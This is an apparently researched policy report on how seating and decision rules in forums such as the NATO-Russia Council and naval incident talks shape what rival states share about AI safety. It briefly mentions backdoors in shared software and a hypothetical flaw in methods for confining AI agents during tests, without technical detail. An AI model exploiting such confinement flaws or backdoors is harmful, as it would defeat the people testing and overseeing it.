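# Decision rules and seating in international forums that share AI safety information among rival states

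## What rival states would share, who sits, and how a forum decides

Governments have begun to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous behaviour, and the states with the strongest AI industries are also commercial and military competitors. An AI accident in one country can cause harm in another, so even competitors have a reason to tell each other what went wrong and how they test. They also have reasons to withhold this information, because a description of a failure can show the recipient how to attack the sender's systems or improve its own. Rival states here are states whose AI or military programmes compete, so that each may lose if the other learns too much.

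Rival states can share AI safety information through a standing forum, which has fixed members and recurring meetings, unlike a single summit. Forums differ in who holds a seat and how they adopt decisions. Whether these differences change what rivals tell each other is an old question, since states set up such forums for military accidents, nuclear reactors and space debris long before they did for AI.

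### What there is to share

AI safety information covers incident reports, known vulnerabilities, developers' safeguards and security practices, and the methods and results of evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do.

Rival states have shared comparable secrets before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that this happened because both sides clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

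AI safety information can seldom be separated cleanly from information that improves capabilities. Evaluators found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built this instruction, first used to measure capabilities, into some of their products to increase them. Bucknall and colleagues name four dangers in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than oneself. It may also expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the layout of networks that an AI system might attack, or give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as through a hidden backdoor in shared software.

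*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers the most usable way to sort the material by risk. An AISI is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The paper sorts information into three tiers, based on whether an item contains a company's proprietary information and whether leaking it could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

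| Tier | Default | Example | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share | A definition of what counts as an AI incident | Very little |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | The full method for drawing a dangerous capability out of a model | Others could draw out the same capability |
| "High Trust" | Withhold from the wider group, perhaps tell a chosen ally | A detailed report of a cyber attack on a leading AI company | Thieves learn where the company is weak |

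An item can change tiers depending on when it is shared and how much detail it includes. Test results that an institute shares before a company releases its model are "High Trust", but the same results drop to the "Gray Area" after release. A vague account of a break-in may be harmless even if a precise one is not. In the table's incident rows, the definition of an incident is at the bottom of the scale and a detailed report of a serious incident is at the top. A forum can therefore do useful work on definitions for years without any member reporting an incident.

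Thurnherr was writing about the international network of institutes, where the fear is that information might leak to a competitor. If the competitor has a seat, it receives the information directly, so every item has to pass a stricter test, and much of the "Gray Area" would probably become too risky to share. Consistent with this, Bucknall and colleagues, who wrote about rivals from the start, rate shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check a claim about an AI system) as easier areas for cooperation than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. Both works classify risks by reasoning and do not measure what states have shared. Thurnherr also warns that her classification depends on conditions that may not last, above all the institutes' reliance on companies that cooperate voluntarily.

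### Who sits, and as what

The simplest arrangement is equal membership, in which every member has the same right to speak, propose and object, whatever its power. The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) provide for participation "in conditions of full equality". The OSCE is a security body of 57 states, including the United States and Russia, and any of them may propose a draft decision.

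Under bloc seating, allies agree on a position first and then meet the rival as one party, so even if thirty states attend, they present only two positions. Allies like this because a bloc is harder to divide. But its delegates arrive with little freedom to respond to what they hear, and the most cautious ally has probably already had to approve anything they want to reveal.

Observers attend meetings but do not take part in decisions. The OSCE has eleven "Partners for Co-operation", including Japan, Israel and Egypt, which join in some of its work but cannot block consensus. A forum may also have tiers of membership, in which full members have rights that associates lack, or an inner group receives papers that other members never see. Tiers are useful when some material is more sensitive than the rest, but they also show the outer members that the others do not trust them.

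Seats can go to representatives from outside foreign ministries. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes bodies open to all states, narrow coalitions of like-minded states, and bodies where companies and civil society groups sit beside governments. Another option is a forum of technical agencies, whose staff may know the subject better but have less authority to speak for the state. The choice of forum can determine whether a country is represented at all. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, while the large Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges.

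### How a forum decides

A decision rule determines how a forum adopts a text, budget, agenda or mandate, or admits a new member. Most forums between rivals use consensus, which the OSCE defines as "the absence of any objection". Consensus is weaker than unanimity, which requires every member to vote in favour, because a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by saying nothing. Under the OSCE's rules, an absent state does not block a decision either, so a state that boycotts a meeting gives up its veto there.

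Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a written draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes a decision unless a member objects in time. This lets a government accept a decision without publicly endorsing it. At the OSCE, members must first agree by consensus to use the procedure.

Consensus minus one lets a forum act over the objection of a single member. The OSCE reserves it for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments, and its forerunner invoked it in July 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia. A forum cannot use the rule against an offender if even one other member objects.

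A qualified majority is a threshold above one half, often with a second condition. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, most European Union laws need the votes of 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), which must also represent 65 per cent of the Union's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a reluctant government cannot help a text pass by staying silent, as it could under consensus.

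Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's financial quota largely determines its votes, and changing the quotas requires 85 per cent of all votes. The United States held 16.52 per cent according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019), enough to block a change that every other member supported. A country can also lose voting weight but gain voting power, measured by how often its vote would tip the result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) recounts a calculation that an earlier reform of the Fund would have had this effect on 38 countries. If an AI forum weighted votes by computing power and set a high threshold, the United States and China would probably each have a veto, and other members would have very little influence.

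The argument for consensus is that it binds governments, since none can later claim that others imposed the text on it. The Helsinki Commission's *The Consensus Rule* (2020), from a US government commission that follows the OSCE, adds that the protection of national priorities is an important reason for states to take part at all. SHR Monitor's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) argues that giving up consensus can help cooperation but will not fix an organisation's other problems. This seems especially true among rivals, because a great power that is outvoted on a matter it cares about may ignore the decision or leave the forum.

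### The arithmetic of consensus

Suppose that each member accepts a given proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The proposal then passes by consensus among n members with probability 0.95^n. The table compares this with two softer rules: a general form of consensus minus one, under which a single objection can never block a proposal, and a rule requiring the agreement of 90 per cent of members. The 90 per cent threshold comes from an OSCE Parliamentary Assembly proposal described by the Helsinki Commission (2017). The calculation leaves out that proposal's further condition on shares of the budget.

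| Members | Consensus | Consensus minus one | 90 per cent of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 29 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 57 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| 193 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | above 0.99 |

With two members, consensus minus one lets either act alone, so the first figure in that column has no practical meaning. Adding members greatly reduces the chance of agreement under consensus but barely affects it under a percentage rule. A body of 193 members would have an even chance of agreeing by consensus only if each member accepted with probability 0.996.

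Real forums reach agreement far more often than the table implies. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI. The chance of that would be one in twenty thousand under the table's faulty assumption that states decide independently of each other.

Allies consider each other's wishes when they decide. NATO takes all its decisions by consensus, and the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* illustrates the rule with the Kosovo conflict. Greece was visibly uncomfortable with going to war but chose not to object, knowing that its allies wished to act. It might have decided differently alone. If each of a forum's 29 members independently has a 0.95 chance of accepting a proposal, the chance of consensus is 0.23. If 28 of them are allies who act as one, the forum has in effect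 two members, and the chance rises to 0.90.

Rivals' decisions can also be negatively correlated, since one state may object because another is in favour. Under consensus, a proposal is at most as likely to pass as the most reluctant member is to accept it. If that member accepts three times in ten, the chance of consensus is at most 0.3, whether the forum has three members or three hundred. Relations between two or three governments are then a much better guide to whether a proposal will pass than the number of members.

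Drafters also soften a text until nobody objects, so a large consensus body may keep adopting documents at a steady rate while the documents have less and less substance. Counting adopted texts will not reveal this failure.

### What a veto cannot reach

All these rules govern decisions that a forum adopts as a body. A member can usually disclose information by its own choice, without a vote. According to the Helsinki Commission, one OSCE state can block activities, new commitments, appointments and budgets. That state cannot stop another delegation from speaking. The OSCE's agendas carry a standing item, "any other business", under which any state may raise any issue. The chair can also issue documents without anyone's approval, though these do not count as OSCE documents.

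Neither a veto nor a majority vote can make a state reveal information. A veto can block a joint report on AI accidents, a budget for a secretariat or the admission of a new member. A majority can pass a resolution demanding a government's incident reports, but the government can still withhold them. Treaties with inspection rights come closest to an exception. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members could fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but each had agreed beforehand to the flights and to the resolution of the sensors.

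Decision rules still affect disclosure indirectly, because members need a meeting to talk, and a meeting needs an agenda, a chair and usually some money. A member that cannot stop others from speaking may still be able to stop the meeting by blocking decisions on these. *Introduction to OSCE Insights 2022* (Friesendorf and Kartsonaki, 2023) reports that in 2022, after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine, the OSCE's members failed to agree on matters vital to keeping the organisation running.

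### When a state has reason to tell

A state that weighs only its own interest will share an item when the expected gain from a safer rival, plus the value of what it expects to learn in return, exceeds the expected cost of leakage:

G + R > q × L

G is the gain from the rival's greater safety, and R is the expected return. L is the damage if someone, including the rival, turns the information against the sender, and q is the probability of that happening. If the same knowledge would make the rival's systems more capable as well as safer, the loss belongs on the right-hand side. The harm to a government's relations with its own AI companies belongs there too. Thurnherr notes that these companies may stop confiding in an institute that passes on their secrets.

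In a hypothetical example, State A has found a flaw in a method that developers use to keep AI agents confined during tests. A serious accident in State B's programme would cause A a loss of 500 units. Sharing the full report would lower the yearly chance of such an accident from 4 to 3 per cent, an expected gain of 5 for A. A also expects reports worth 2 in return. But the full report contains working attack code, which has a 10 per cent chance of being misused. Misuse would cause a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. This exceeds the total expected gain of 7, so A shares nothing.

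Now suppose A removes the code and sends a summary. The summary helps B a little less, so the gain is 4, but the chance of misuse falls to 3 per cent, for a loss of 3. With the return of 2, the total gain is 6, so A sends the summary. A would send it even with no hope of a return, because the gain of 4 is still larger than the loss of 3. This is roughly the reasoning in the case of the permissive action links.

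Suppose next that A can share its summary only in a forum of 29 members. If each of the 28 recipients carries a separate 3 per cent risk of misusing it, the chance that at least one does so is 57 per cent, and A's expected loss rises from 3 to 57. A would come out ahead only if nearly every member gave it as much in return as B does, which would put its gain at 60 against that loss of 57. The assumption that the risks are independent is as doubtful here as it was for votes, but it is hard to dispute that more recipients mean more risk of a leak, a point Thurnherr also makes.

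Seating can therefore change disclosure even where the decision rule does not affect it. Adding members raises q, and regular meetings may raise R, because a state that expects to meet the same members again has some reason to share information in return. No government can estimate these terms reliably, and the condition leaves out embarrassment, which may be the most common reason states withhold incident reports. The condition can help identify what a given seat or rule could change, but it cannot predict what a particular ministry will do.

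### The forums of late 2026

Each of the AI forums that exist in late 2026 has a different gap. The international network of AI safety institutes, whose members are government testing bodies, began in 2024 without China. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai has 29 founding states, including China and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The list of founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but no other state is included. The United Nations has a scientific panel of individual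 experts and a global dialogue open to all its members, so no government is excluded by rule, but anything a state says in the dialogue reaches up to 192 others.

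## The NATO-Russia councils, 1997 to 2022

The AI forums are too young to show what happens when rivals change the seating of an existing forum. NATO and Russia made such a change in 2002, when they replaced a council in which the allies faced Russia as one party with one in which every state had an equal seat. They kept most of the same subjects. This is a rare case in diplomacy of something close to an experiment on seating, but it was not a clean one, because NATO grew from 16 to 28 members between 1997 and 2013 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had just given both sides a new reason to cooperate.

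### A council of two parties

NATO and Russia created the Permanent Joint Council through the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security*, which their leaders signed in Paris on 27 May 1997. BITS's *Formal NATO-Russia Relations* explains that the act was a political commitment, not a treaty. The act gave the council three chairs: NATO's Secretary General, a representative of one ally in rotation, and a representative of Russia. Ambassadors were to meet monthly, and foreign and defence ministers twice a year. The two sides set the agenda jointly and promised to inform each other of the security problems they faced and the measures they planned. They excluded the internal matters of NATO, its members and Russia from consultation, and neither side gained a veto over the other's actions.

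Joint decisions already required consensus, though only between two parties, NATO and Russia. Russia met the allies after they had agreed among themselves. In *The NATO–Russia Council*, Lunn (2013) calls this a "one to one" relationship, in which Russia could speak but had little chance to influence what NATO decided. An ally persuaded by a Russian argument during a meeting would have had to reopen a position that all the others had accepted. Russian officials complained that the council was a discussion club, but Lunn considers it reasonably effective for exchanging information.

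### Twenty equal seats

The leaders of the nineteen allies and Russia created the NATO-Russia Council in Rome on 28 May 2002. NATO later described it as a "consensus-based body of equal members". Some allies had wanted to keep parts of the old council, while others insisted on replacing it entirely. According to Lunn's interviewees, Secretary General Lord Robertson settled the argument by reciting Monty Python's entire "dead parrot" sketch to the meeting, with the old council as the parrot.

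Under the Rome Declaration (NATO, 2002), members would act "in their national capacities". Alexander Grushko, later Russia's ambassador to NATO, recalled that negotiators kept this phrase in brackets, as unagreed text, until the last minute. The same sentence required members to act consistently with their "collective commitments and obligations". An ally could therefore speak for itself but was still bound by what it had agreed with the other allies.

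Delegations sat in alphabetical order. Ambassadors were to meet at least once a month, and any member could call an extraordinary meeting. A Preparatory Committee, in which every member took part on an equal basis, met twice a month to draft work plans and check progress on them. The council could set up working groups, which drew on the resources of NATO's existing committees. *Как создавался и работал Совет Россия—НАТО*, a history of the council by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts more than 25 groups and committees over the council's lifetime. National delegations at NATO staffed them, joined by experts from their capitals when needed.

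Russia gave up its share of the chair in this exchange. Both sides had found the old council's three-way chair cumbersome, and NATO's Secretary General alone chaired the new council. His deputy normally chaired the ambassadors' meetings and NATO staff chaired the working groups, so Russia had an equal seat, but a NATO official ran every meeting.

The council also set its agenda by consensus, so any member could keep a subject off it. RFE/RL's *Russia and NATO launched a new security cooperation forum*, a report from the time of the founding, adds that the allies could withdraw a disputed item and debate it among themselves. They could also veto a subject if they thought sharing information about it with Russia would harm them. This rule came closer to controlling disclosure than the OSCE's open agenda does.

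In December 2003, Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, had just mediated the departure of Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, and offered his NATO colleagues a detailed briefing. NATO refused to put Georgia on the agenda of the ministers' meeting, according to Paul Fritch, who headed the Russia section of NATO's staff and whose recollections Lunn prints. The agenda rule thus kept a member's information on the month's most pressing security issue out of the forum, although Ivanov could still brief each ally privately.

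### What the members told each other

The council's exchange most similar to sharing AI safety information concerned accidents with nuclear weapons. Its four nuclear powers took turns demonstrating how they would respond to one: Russia in 2004, Britain in 2005, the United States in 2006 and France in 2007. Each host ran through a disaster scenario in real time and gave visitors some insight into its safety and security procedures. This let the host teach them something useful without admitting to any accidents or discussing how it might use its weapons. A senior NATO official told Lunn that he regretted the end of these visits, because it made sense for professionals in the field to know each other.

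Members also shared lessons from recent terrorist attacks. Unlike the nuclear scenarios, these were real incidents, but a government can describe an attack by a common enemy with less embarrassment than a failure of its own. The counter-terrorism group, which officials rated among the most successful, developed technology to detect explosives from a distance in places such as metro stations. A separate working group ran the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, and Kommersant lists a system for exchanging air traffic information as one of the council's counter-terrorism projects. NATO and Russia also held joint submarine rescue exercises.

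NATO briefed Russia on the situation in Afghanistan, and Russia contributed expert assessments, especially of security in the north. Although Russia was an equal member of the council, the allies' rules on classified material severely limited what they could tell it, because it had no troops in the NATO-led mission. When Russia asked to attend the meetings of the roughly fifty countries with troops in Afghanistan, some allies objected that it would gain privileged access to NATO's decisions.

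The new seating does not fully explain these exchanges, because several of the subjects had come up before 2002. The Founding Act already listed nuclear safety and air traffic safety. NATO and Russia agreed a work programme on search and rescue at sea in December 2000. The Rome Declaration refers to an existing framework document on rescuing submarine crews and to continuing the consultations between nuclear experts. Regular exchanges on terrorist threats began in the months after September 2001, under the old council. However, Lunn describes nothing under the old council like the four accident demonstrations.

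Fritch's account also suggests that political attention mattered as much as structure. He considers December 2004 to December 2006 the closest the relationship came to normal. Leaders took little interest in those years, and working-level officials achieved a remarkable amount. Two of the four demonstrations took place then. During the Iraq war, Fritch recalls, the allies' infighting left them little time or energy for new cooperation with Russia, even though their open disagreement should have given Russia the twenty separate voices it had wanted.

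### Missile defence and military transparency

Missile defence was the council's most important failure. At a summit in Lisbon in November 2010, NATO invited Russia to explore cooperation in defending their territories against missiles. Little came of the invitation, and Lunn's account helps explain why. The United States discussed its own plans with Russia bilaterally, and the 28 allies discussed NATO's system among themselves because they regarded it as part of their collective defence. This left the council's working group, which included all 29 members, with general aims and principles to discuss.

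The group considered joint centres for combining data and planning operations, and a regular exchange of information about each side's current missile defences. Members held a computer-based exercise but did not agree on the information exchange. NATO officials then complained that Russia was treating the exercise as support for the joint approach it preferred. Russia asked to observe all of NATO's discussions of missile defence, and NATO refused because they were internal. The allies took a common position, so the number of members was not the obstacle.

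Russia was the main holdout on conventional military forces. Germany, acting in its national capacity as the Rome Declaration intended, proposed a set of transparency measures that included unilateral offers of information and covered only past exercises. It had discussed the idea at length with Russia and began with high hopes, but Russia rejected even this. Several allies also disliked the proposal, partly because it did not make reciprocity a core principle and partly because of the way Germany had negotiated it.

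One explanation Lunn heard for Russia's attitude was that Western countries were already so open that Russia had little to gain. In the condition for sharing set out earlier, this puts Russia's expected return, R, close to zero. An official also spoke of an "allergy to transparency" in Russia's defence ministry while it was reorganising its forces. Russia similarly resisted Allied attempts to discuss its short-range nuclear weapons.

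Russia sometimes chose to inform the others. In July 2013 its deputy defence minister gave the council a detailed briefing on the upcoming exercise Zapad 2013, and NATO officials welcomed the briefing even though he also used it to criticise a NATO exercise. The council had the same seats and decision rule as when Russia refused Germany's offer.

### Four halts

The councils stopped or shrank four times, each time after one side used force. The table combines NATO's chronology with accounts by BITS, Lunn and Kommersant.

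| Occasion | Who halted the work | What stopped | What stayed open | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | Russia, in protest at NATO's intervention | Russia's participation in the Permanent Joint Council | Peacekeeping alongside NATO troops in Bosnia and Kosovo | Cooperation resumed in February 2000 |
| Georgia, 2008 | NATO foreign ministers, on 19 August | Formal council meetings and some cooperation | Work on drug trafficking and terrorism | Informal contact from December 2008; NATO agreed to resume formal contact in April 2009 |
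| Crimea, 2014 | NATO foreign ministers, on 1 April | All practical civilian and military cooperation | Meetings of ambassadors and more senior officials | Political meetings only |
| Full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Meetings lapsed after Russia's attack | All council meetings | Contact outside the council | No meeting since 12 January 2022 |

The consensus rule did not stop the allies from suspending the council's work in 2008 or 2014. Russia could have blocked a suspension in the council itself, but the allies made the decision at NATO meetings, where Russia had no seat. A veto lets a member block a forum's decisions, but it cannot make the other members attend. The other seven members of the Arctic Council paused their work with Russia in much the same way in 2022.

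In the 2008 crisis, the allies stopped the formal meetings but let some technical work continue. In the 2014 crisis, they stopped the technical work but kept the ambassadors' meetings so that both sides could exchange views on it. The 2014 decision did more damage to the sharing of safety information, because the experts who shared it met in the working groups.

Even a short halt could have lasting effects. Formal contact resumed within eight months of the Georgian war, but the nuclear accident demonstrations did not. Members had proposed another, to be hosted by an ally that kept no short-range nuclear weapons on its soil. Disagreements with Russia and among the allies had already delayed it, and the war ended the series. The nuclear experts also lost their separate group when the council merged its working groups in 2008. Seminars on nuclear doctrine continued, and participants at one in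 The Hague in July 2013 remarked on how frank the four nuclear powers had been.

After Russia annexed Crimea, ambassadors were still allowed to meet, but the council did not meet between June 2014 and April 2016. NATO lists ten meetings between 2016 and 2019, with Ukraine as the first item on the agenda. According to Kommersant, members also discussed military activity and how to lower the risk of incidents. In 2021 Russia suspended its mission to NATO and closed the alliance's offices in Moscow. The council met only once more before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

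### Whether the council still exists

In June 2022, NATO's leaders declared that they could no longer consider Russia a partner. This did not formally end the council, and the Rome Declaration has no clause for ending it. Lozo (2026) states in *Russia’s history myths unmasked* that neither the West nor Russia had officially revoked the Founding Act as of November 2025.

On 3 December 2025, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said Secretary General Mark Rutte had told allied ministers that the council no longer existed. Sikorski added that neither the council nor the Founding Act was still in effect, according to *NATO has decided to disband NATO-Russia Council, says Sikorski*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. UNN's *NATO-Russia Council officially ceased to exist* reports that he also described this as something earlier Polish governments had sought. But the Polish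 government's summary of the meeting, Gov.pl's *Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski takes part in NATO foreign ministers meeting* (2025), does not mention a dissolution. Almost a year later, Kommersant still attributed the news to Sikorski and not to a NATO document.

Russia did not contest the announcement. According to TASS's *Russian security official calls NATO Moscow’s enemy*, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said he shared NATO's excitement, since NATO was an enemy. The formal position therefore rests on one minister's account of what Rutte said. In practice, the council had fallen out of use well before then.

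Some contact continues without the council. Grushko, by then a deputy foreign minister, said in early 2026 that a hotline between Russia and NATO still existed, according to Haqqin.az's *США не хотят видеть Украину в Анкаре*. In September, NATO's spokesperson confirmed that Russia had sent the alliance an informal document and that NATO had replied, as Gândul's *Șeful NATO răspunde la amenințările nucleare ale Rusiei* reports. The exchange concerned military threats.

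Fakti.bg's *Kushner Sees NATO–Russia Council as a Model for Europe* reports, citing a Washington Post columnist, that the US negotiator Jared Kushner sees the council as a possible model for talks between Russia and European states. He would like these talks to proceed alongside negotiations on a ceasefire in Ukraine, but European governments want the ceasefire first.

### Real or nominal equality

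Russian officials had long argued that the equality agreed in 2002 existed only on paper. The Russian senator Konstantin Kosachev said in 2016 that the founders had meant the council to have 29 equal participants, each free to depart from NATO's position. In practice, he said in the same remarks, republished by the Russian International Affairs Council, it was still a channel between Russia and NATO, "not a council". Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told one meeting that he felt more like a guest than a full member, according to NATO officials. NATO blamed the breakdown on Russia's use of force in Georgia and Ukraine. Grushko answered in 2019 that NATO had abandoned any positive agenda with Russia, according to Proto Thema's *Russia and NATO cut ties completely* (2019).

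Lunn's interviews offer a way to test the Russian complaint. He conducted them at NATO between May 2012 and July 2013, with officials from national delegations and NATO's staff who worked on the council. Lunn had worked on NATO's staff and later ran the secretariat of its parliamentary assembly. His sources probably favoured NATO if they favoured either side, so their admissions about allied coordination deserve some weight.

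The officials admitted that the 29 members discussed only some subjects freely. On others, the allies agreed a position beforehand and presented it together. Some subjects never reached the agenda, because the allies considered them NATO's own business or because they belonged to talks between the United States and Russia. NATO had no formal definition of its own business, but one official said that the more sensitive the issue, the more some members insisted on unity. For short-range nuclear weapons, the allies set up a new committee to work out what transparency they would seek from Russia, and they planned to agree a common position there before any discussion in the council. The Permanent Joint Council had worked the same way, and Lunn remarks that the practice was far from over.

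Other officials played down prior coordination, saying that the allies found it hard to agree on anything and that Russia knew about their differences from dealing with individual allied governments. Linas Linkevičius, a former Lithuanian ambassador to NATO, recalled that many allies had strongly opposed agreeing positions in advance, but also that Russia had tried to use their differences to split the alliance. Allies coordinated because they feared that Russia would divide them, and Russia treated them as a bloc because they coordinated, so each side could justify its conduct by pointing to the other's.

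The complaint was therefore accurate for the most sensitive subjects, but much less so for the working groups on terrorism or civil emergencies. Allied coordination helps explain why Russia had so little influence on missile defence. It does not explain why Russia declined to describe its exercises or its short-range nuclear weapons, even when Germany approached it separately. Nor does it explain the halts of 2008 and 2014, which followed Russian military action.

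### What the new seats altered

The 2002 change let Russia hear individual allies' views directly inside the forum, at least on less sensitive matters. It also gave officials a reason to meet often. Russians saw up close how an alliance works by consensus, and NATO's staff learned how Russian officials worked. Lunn's interviewees disagreed about whether this mattered. Some doubted that twenty years of regular contact had changed how Russia's foreign and defence establishment saw NATO. Others thought governments had invested too little in the council to judge.

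Equal seating made it harder to discuss the most sensitive information, because every member took part. Neither the United States nor Russia wanted 29 states discussing their bilateral nuclear negotiations. Russia had wanted equality among all members, but when its own secrets were at stake it preferred a smaller group, and its officials sometimes asked to confine nuclear matters to the nuclear powers. France was also reluctant to see these matters on the agenda.

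The equal format did not make it easy to add new subjects either. In 2013 Lavrov suggested that the council take up cyber security, perhaps the closest to AI of the subjects Lunn mentions. The members did not agree, because the allies had not yet decided on a common position.

An equal seat in the council also gave Russia no part in NATO's decisions, which it wanted to influence above all. By 2013, NATO officials noticed that Russia was becoming more interested in NATO's arrangements with other partners, in which the 28 allies sat opposite a single state. The 2002 council had been created to replace that format.

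## Military safety channels between the United States and its rivals

The number of members in the NATO-Russia Council, the allies' habit of agreeing in advance and the state of relations with Moscow all affected what members told each other, so their effects are hard to separate. An arrangement between two states is simpler, because each side has one seat and a veto, whatever the text says. If some of these arrangements work better than others, neither seating nor the decision rule can explain the difference.

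Three military safety channels between the United States and its main rivals have had different results. The US and Soviet navies began annual safety reviews under a 1972 agreement and held them through most crises of the later Cold War. The US and Chinese militaries set up similar talks in 1998, which China broke off in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan. A US-Russian commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty last met in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

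### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, US and Soviet warships bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships and practised attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the US carrier Essex, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. John Warner, the US Navy Secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev.

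According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement requires commanders to avoid collisions and stay out of the other navy's formations. It bans simulated attacks, launching objects towards the other side's vessels, and shining lights on their bridges. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on reports of incidents, so complaints don't have to wait for the annual meeting where delegations review how the agreement is working.

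Soviet negotiators also wanted a minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but the United States refused, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). The U.S.-Soviet agreement thus regulates how ships behave near each other, but not how close they may come or where they may sail.

Vice Admiral J. P. "Blackie" Weinel led the US delegation at the first review of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, held in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) records that he told his officers to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets", to listen as much as they talked, and to accept that the Russians could be right. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev calmly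 ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man. The review led to a protocol, signed that month, that extended the agreement's ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

The navies kept their discussions private. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler writes that the US Navy's staff stamped papers for the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral making an admission that no vote could have forced. The admiral said that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promised to punish him.

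The reviews also changed what crews did. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how US aircraft joined up with their bombers near American exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes both remarks.

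Incident counts are much weaker evidence. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement, but he takes the figure from an article by a retired US admiral and does not explain what counted as an incident. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 is a better sign that the rules mattered. Nearly 150 US and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

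### Reviews in bad years

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested the annual review. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already considered delaying it or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna.

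A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against delay. He warned that the Soviet Union could claim that the United States had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and he said the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County. His view prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow on schedule. The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish social programme outside the capital. Their hosts were offended and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

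In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner west of Sakhalin, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the harassment stopped. Winkler reports that at the 1984 review, a US admiral found his Soviet counterparts open about their conduct and anxious to save the agreement. Another US delegate thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because it made the navy the only Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart.

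The exception was the 1985 review, which the navies held in November, about six months late. In March a Soviet sentry in East Germany had killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army officer, and the Soviet Union neither apologised nor compensated his family. *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, a news agency report in the Los Angeles Times from the time, says the Soviet delegation withdrew after the Pentagon announced that it would cut the review's social events. *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, a later editorial in the same newspaper, adds that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had acted over the navy's protests and without consulting the Secretary of State. Winkler, however, says that Weinberger himself postponed the review. The 1985 reports are probably more reliable on this, since a State Department spokesman confirmed the Soviet withdrawal at the time.

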